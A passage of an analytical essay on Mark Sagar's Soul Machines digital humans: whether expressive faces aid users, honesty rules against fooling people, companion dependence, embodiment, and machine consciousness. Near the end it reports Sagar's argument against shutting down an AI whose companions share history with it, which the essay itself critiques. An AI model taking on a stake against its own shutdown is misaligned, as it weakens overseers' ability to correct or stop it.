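The company's collapse is weak evidence about whether Sagar's model of the mind is any good, because the company wasn't selling that model. If its commercial characters lacked BabyX's more complex intelligence, then no bank or airline tried that intelligence and rejected it. The US$135 million from investors is equally weak evidence that the model is good. Investors were betting that businesses would pay for digital humans, and they could have been right even if those digital humans had no virtual dopamine.

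Sagar's claim about users has held up less well. He said people would find it easier to work with a machine that had an expressive face, and the products had one. ANZ ran Jamie for roughly four years, long enough to find out whether customers came back, and then dropped it. Air New Zealand chose a cartoon. If a face had made the software much easier to work with, at least one of the two companies would have had a strong reason to keep paying for it.

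However, managers with budgets made the choice. A face might help a bank's customers a little but cost the bank far more than that help is worth. Sagar would then be right that a face helps people but would have misjudged the market. Animating a face may also become cheaper, as generating text has.

A fair test would give different groups of people the same task and the same language model, presented as plain text, a voice or a digital human. The researchers could count how many people in each group finished the task and how many chose to use the assistant again. They should also include some wrong answers and compare how often each group notices them. If people catch fewer mistakes when a friendly face delivers them, Goldberg's worry would matter more than any gain in ease of use.

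## Long interviews on cooperation, deception and machine minds

Sagar usually replied to worries like Goldberg's by saying that people can see through a machine with a face more easily than one without. He made this argument mostly in long interviews, where he also explained what limits he put on the technology and whether he thought a machine could have a mind.

Several of these interviews are undated, but their contents suggest when they took place. Thought Economics dates *Creating Digital People* (2023) to October 2023, but Sagar describes a Covid project in it as current work, so he more likely gave the interview in 2020 or 2021. In his interview with Lee and in *Digital Humans*, from the podcast Building the Open Metaverse, he mentions making a celebrity look younger. Both conversations probably date from about 2022.

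### From cooperation to a readable face

Sagar's early version of the argument, from about 2016, was about control. He complained to IEEE EMBS that AI programs were "munching on lots of big data" with nothing to ground the results in a social consequence. He said people tend to ostracise anyone who lacks social values, and that future AI might need a human connection as part of the loop. Developers have since provided one such connection by training language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. This gives the models' behaviour a social consequence, though the connection is weaker than that between a parent and a baby.

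Sagar told Thought Economics that human cooperation had put people on the moon, built microprocessors and advanced medicine, and that cooperation with intelligent machines would "define the next era of history". He used almost the same sentence in November 2023, in Techopedia's *What This Leading Scientist Says We Should Know About Humanized AI*, and added that he wanted people and machines to work together as fluidly as jazz musicians trading riffs.

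Sagar explained to Lee that people who work together constantly read each other's faces and notice when the signals conflict. If somebody says "yes, this is great, let's do it" with a withdrawn expression, a colleague will suspect they're just being polite and ask what's wrong. Each person uses such signals to form a theory of mind about the other. Sagar concluded that machines should operate on the same principles, so that people can form a theory of mind about them too. He told Techopedia that the machine should notice when a customer looks confused, and that the customer should be able to tell what the machine is attending to.

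His best example is Baxter, a production-line robot with eyes on a small screen. The eyes looked towards where the arm was about to move, and people stood back.

Baxter's eyes were useful because the same plan controlled both them and the arm. If the engineers had animated the eyes separately to look friendly, workers would have read them just as readily, and some would have been hit by the arm. A face helps people predict a system only if its expression reliably tracks what the system will do.

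Suppose an assistant gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and its face looks doubtful during 8 of those 10 and during 9 of the 90 correct ones. When the face looks doubtful, the answer is wrong 8 times out of 17, or nearly half the time. When it looks confident, the answer is wrong 2 times out of 83, or about 2 percent. Now suppose the face follows the tone of the script instead, and looks doubtful equally often whether the answer is right or wrong. Answers given with a confident look are then wrong 10 percent of the time, the same as with no face at all. Users will probably still treat the look as informative, because they are used to confident looks meaning something.

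Sagar told Techopedia that "the face is the mirror of the brain". In a digital human, this is true only if the designers build it that way, and his own teams often had reasons not to. *A Digital Human for Delivering a Remote Loneliness and Stress Intervention* (Loveys, Sagar and colleagues, 2021) describes a character called Bella, whose expressions of joy and concern came from tags that people had added to her script by hand. Bella had a virtual nervous system, but the researchers left it out of the study to keep the experiment controlled.

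Commercial customers wanted control as well. On Building the Open Metaverse, Sagar described a sliding scale of autonomy, with BabyX at one end and characters for companies at the other. He said a company doesn't want its digital doctor to start crying, and that many customers preferred scripted answers to ones that might go in an unexpected direction. That preference is sensible, but it is a serious problem for his argument. If a face accurately showed what the software was doing, a bank would be paying for a face that sometimes looked lost in front of its customers. The problem gets worse if the words come from another company's language model, because the software that moves the face may have no information about how reliable they are.

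On the same podcast, Sagar thought smart speakers had a privacy fault similar to that of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which lip-reads the crew through a red lens without their knowledge. People can't tell when the speakers are listening. If a digital human were visibly listening, people could go into another room or turn it off, and he called this more honest. But a digital human's face can look away while the microphone stays on. It is more dependable to tell people in words, as the researchers did in the trial with Bella, where they told participants that the system continuously took in speech and video.

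His examples also support the case for human faces less than he seems to have noticed. He told Thought Economics that people already cooperate fluently with horses and herding dogs, which have abilities that people lack. A shepherd reads a dog by its posture and movement. C-3PO, the *Star Wars* robot he mentions in several interviews as a model of easy cooperation, has a metal face that doesn't move. The robot Baxter had cartoon eyes. In each case people need behaviour they can predict. A realistic human face is one way to provide it, but there may be cheaper ways.

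Sagar also told Lee that he had started working with Henderson because he hoped to model how people learn to cooperate with children and then apply the same principles to digital characters. This would be a deeper result than a readable face, because a character that had learned to cooperate would presumably do so even when nobody was looking at it.

### Never fool the user

Sagar told Thought Economics that users must always know they are dealing with a digital person and that "you cannot create any dependency". Soul Machines also chose not to work with politics, sex or weapons. In June 2021, 95bFM's *Making "Digital Twin" AI w/ Mark Sagar* covered a recent decision to limit who could use the company's technology, and the grey area this created.

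One possible case in that grey area is the company's digital person Florence, which the World Health Organization used to correct Covid myths and encourage people to stop smoking. Sagar told Thought Economics that a digital person turns a visit to a web page into "more of a social contract", so people feel more compelled to act. In 2020 and 2021 a message about Covid could be political whether or not its author meant it to be. If a digital face makes people more likely to quit smoking, it might also make them more likely to take out a loan.

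When Lee asked whether AI should carry markers that distinguish it from a human, Sagar said "Yes, 100%". He thought a virtual doctor should look serious and fairly realistic, because a cartoon would feel inappropriate, but that something like a deepfake went too far. Anyone who made one would have to keep the user aware that it wasn't a real person. He repeated to Techopedia that a digital human should have realistic expressions but shouldn't be designed to fool anybody visually.

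This rule is in slight tension with his ambitions as an artist. He told Thought Economics about a short film with a digital actress, made years before, and recalled the moment he found himself thinking about her life instead of analysing her face. "That's when I knew we'd crossed a threshold," he said. The film doesn't contradict the rule, because viewers know what they have come to see. But he also wanted users to feel that a character was a person even though they knew it was artificial, and he was very good at producing that feeling.

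In October 2026 the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued against making avatars that pass for real people. He was writing not about Sagar but about Griffin, a model just announced by the company Tavus that people on a video call cannot tell from a real person. In Nautilus' *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026), Seth called this "a terrible development" that would help scammers, exploit loneliness and make it hard to trust anything. He accepted that some humanlike behaviour may be difficult to avoid in AI, and may even help, but he couldn't think of a legitimate situation in which people should be unable to tell an avatar from a person. He also quoted the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who warned in 2023 that "counterfeit people" threaten democracy because they can talk citizens into almost anything.

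Sagar and Seth agree on the central point, since Sagar's rule would also forbid a product like Griffin unless it constantly identified itself. They would probably disagree about how safe it is to start. Seth recalled a company's presentation from about 2018 that began with recorded interviews with Holocaust survivors, which pupils could question. The company then proposed having AI generate answers the survivors had never given, and later suggested avatars of dead parents and children. Each step followed fairly naturally from the one before. Sagar's digital twins of celebrities belong somewhere in the same progression, and a company policy kept them from going further.

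A company policy is weak protection. Soul Machines could control what its own customers did but not what Tavus did, and now that Soul Machines is in receivership, someone else may decide what happens to its characters. The policy was also easier to keep when realism was difficult. For most of Sagar's career, people could tell after a few seconds that a digital human was artificial, so designers lost almost nothing by being honest about it.

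The rule against dependence is harder to apply, because Sagar also supported digital companions for people who badly needed company. He told Thought Economics that he had a "love-hate relationship with technology" and that people need plenty of time with other people and with nature. He thought that a human carer would ideally keep someone with dementia mentally active, but that the economy had made one-to-one care unaffordable and a digital person could do some of the work. On Building the Open Metaverse, he said that people will tell a digital human things they wouldn't tell a real person, because they don't feel judged.

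Loveys and colleagues recruited 30 adults at higher risk from Covid, 22 of them aged 70 or over, for a trial of Bella. They asked participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with Bella for a week. Half started at once and the rest waited a week. Six people dropped out. Those who lived independently mostly managed well, while nursing home residents needed a caregiver's help. The trial was a pilot, meant to test whether people would use such a system and whether a larger study was practical, so it can't establish whether Bella made anyone less lonely.

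Many of Bella's tasks encouraged people to connect with others, such as by contacting an old friend or relative, or telling someone what they appreciated about them. This is about as good an answer to the worry about dependence as a designer could give. But the team also wrote Bella's lines to build a relationship, with personal disclosures, empathy and statements about how much she valued the friendship. According to the article, digital humans in "high oxytocin mode" also show attachment and distress at separation, which can help to build a bond. The study didn't use that feature. A product probably couldn't use it without breaking Sagar's rule, because the digital human's distress would give a lonely person a reason not to log off.

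The philosopher Robert Sparrow rejects the whole approach. In Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection*, he argues that a digital companion may make people feel less lonely for a moment but "doesn't change the fact that they're still alone". He is right if loneliness is a lack of people who care, and making the companion more realistic won't help, but if loneliness is only a painful feeling, relieving it would be enough. Bella's kindness exercises at least try to make people less alone as well as relieve the feeling.

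James Muldoon, who interviewed users of companion apps, explains in Privacy International's *Ghosts in the SheLLM* that many had turned to AI when they were already lonely or had lost a partner. So if a survey finds that users are lonelier, that doesn't show the apps caused it. To test that, researchers would have to assign people to a companion at random, as in Bella's trial but for much longer, and count how often they saw friends as well as asking how they felt. Elizabeth Broadbent, who worked on that trial, told RNZ (2025) that she was still hopeful, but that advances in AI had increased the risks in the last few years and she wanted better regulation.

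### Language models as one part of a mind

When language models became popular, Sagar told Techopedia that they were "very significant" and "a component of cognition", and that the relationships between words structure a good deal of human thought. But he said they weren't doing visual perception or emotional processing. Babies learn that something is heavy or hot by handling it and get the word from a caregiver, whereas a language model starts from the words.

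The remark about perception is now out of date. Leading models in 2026 take in pictures and sound as well as text, and Griffin does so in live conversation. These models can also recognise a worried face or an irritated voice and respond appropriately, which covers much of what Soul Machines' customers would have meant by emotional processing.

Sagar meant something more by it. In BabyX, emotion changes what the system pays attention to and how fast it learns. Most language models keep the same connection strengths after training, so a user's delight or anger can affect the rest of the conversation but doesn't change the network. Whether lasting changes would improve these models is an open question, since people who are frightened or in love can learn false things as quickly as true ones.

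His point about handling things has better support. According to Shimabukuro (2026), whose article ChatGPT helped to write, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called language models "wordsmiths in the dark" at a conference in 2026. They can discuss a cup or a stairway without the practical grasp of three dimensions that a robot needs to pick up the cup or climb the stairs. In *Jennifer Prendki explains why AI needs to emulate life* (Middlebrooks, 2025), the interviewer explains that Prendki, who has worked on large AI models, came to believe that current AI needs inspiration from living organisms, a view close to Sagar's.

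Some companies now teach machines roughly the way Sagar had in mind. Salivio (2026), in *Reimagine Robotics emerges with AI factory training platform*, describes a system that lets factory workers show a robot a task, watch it try, and correct its mistakes. The robot's body matters because the robot has to deal with what happens when it drops something, but it doesn't need a face or simulated feelings to learn this way.

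The part of the embodiment argument that still holds is about acting in the world, so it offers little support for a digital human on a bank's website. Such a character has only a head and shoulders and never touches anything, whereas BabyX had a piano to play.

Sagar also told Techopedia that engineers should be able to achieve general intelligence by emulating all the systems that human intelligence is built on. That may well be true, but it doesn't rule out quite different methods that get there sooner. He had guessed on Building the Open Metaverse that truly intelligent characters might be 50 years away, though he expected some very impressive technology before then. The impressive technology arrived within months, and 50 years now looks far too long. His fellow guest, Vladimir Mastilović of Epic Games, doubted that such characters would ever do more than simulate intelligence.

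### Consciousness, suffering and the off switch

Sagar has long been open to the idea that a machine could have a mind. He told IEEE EMBS that a process is "independent of the substrate", the material it runs on. He still calls the movement of water in a computer simulation "flow", although he knows it consists of bits turning on and off. He wondered whether people should likewise use the language of human behaviour for what a machine does.

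The example works well for behaviour. "Flow" describes a pattern of movement, which the simulation has. "Looks for its mother" might also describe a pattern. It is much less clear that "feels abandoned" does, and people would care most about that description.

Sagar told Lee that consciousness might be a fundamental property of matter, or might come from the way matter is organised or from its dynamics, but he didn't choose between them. When Thought Economics asked about his legacy, he said he hoped his work would advance the discussion of consciousness and sentience, partly because of what it would mean for the treatment of animals. Sentience also comes up in Minter Dialogue, an undated podcast about the obstacles to sentient AI, and in Technically Human's *Soul Machines* (2023), where Deb Donig discusses when a machine is "teetering on sentience".

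Sagar was firmer about suffering. He told Lee he wanted future AI to be compassionate and to understand people's struggles, but added almost at once that he didn't believe a digital model would ever understand human suffering "unless it actually has a human life". He said it would have an abstract idea of suffering and could relate to people on that basis.

This is consistent with what he said about water. His objection is that the machine lacks the right history, and a machine with a different history might do better. But people comfort each other despite big differences in experience. A nurse who has never lost a child can understand a good deal about a grieving parent from listening and from other losses. If understanding comes in degrees, a machine that has absorbed an enormous number of human accounts of grief may have some, or may only talk as if it did. Sagar's doubt matters most for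 the lonely people he hoped to help, who would see concern on the face of a character that, in his view, couldn't fully understand why they were sad.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel told the Sentience Institute podcast in 2024 that designers should make machines that evoke emotional reactions appropriate to what the machines are. They shouldn't put a sentient machine in a bland box, or make people so attached to a machine without feelings that they sacrifice too much for it. By that standard the commercial digital humans look worse than BabyX, because they had simpler inner workings but faces just as capable of winning people over.

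Lee also asked whether people owe AI anything, such as kindness or not shutting it down. Sagar said that was a long way off, and compared shutting down an AI to deleting a photo album of the last ten years of somebody's life. The owner would feel a terrible loss because the pictures record experiences shared with friends and family. Similarly, if C-3PO were switched off, its companions would lose their shared history, which he called "a legacy of value", whether or not the robot minded. He thought the robot's body mattered even if the memories were stored elsewhere, because people would feel that the memories were in it.

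The argument is appealing and avoids having to decide whether the machine is conscious, but it protects the people who are fond of the machine, not the machine itself. A backup would remove most of the objection, as it does with photographs. The argument would also give no protection to a robot that could suffer but had no friends, even though such a robot would need it most.

The argument also fits badly with his rule against dependence. The longer somebody talks to a digital companion, the more history they share and the more it would hurt to lose the companion. That gives the person a reason to keep paying a company that may raise its prices or go bankrupt. In March 2025, Sagar was still discussing the ethics of relations between people and machines on Rachel Hunter's podcast Human / Spirit (*Creating Emotionally Intelligent AI with Mark Sagar*, 2025). Less than a year later, Soul Machines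 was in receivership, and anyone who had grown attached to one of its characters had to wait to see whether a buyer would keep it running.
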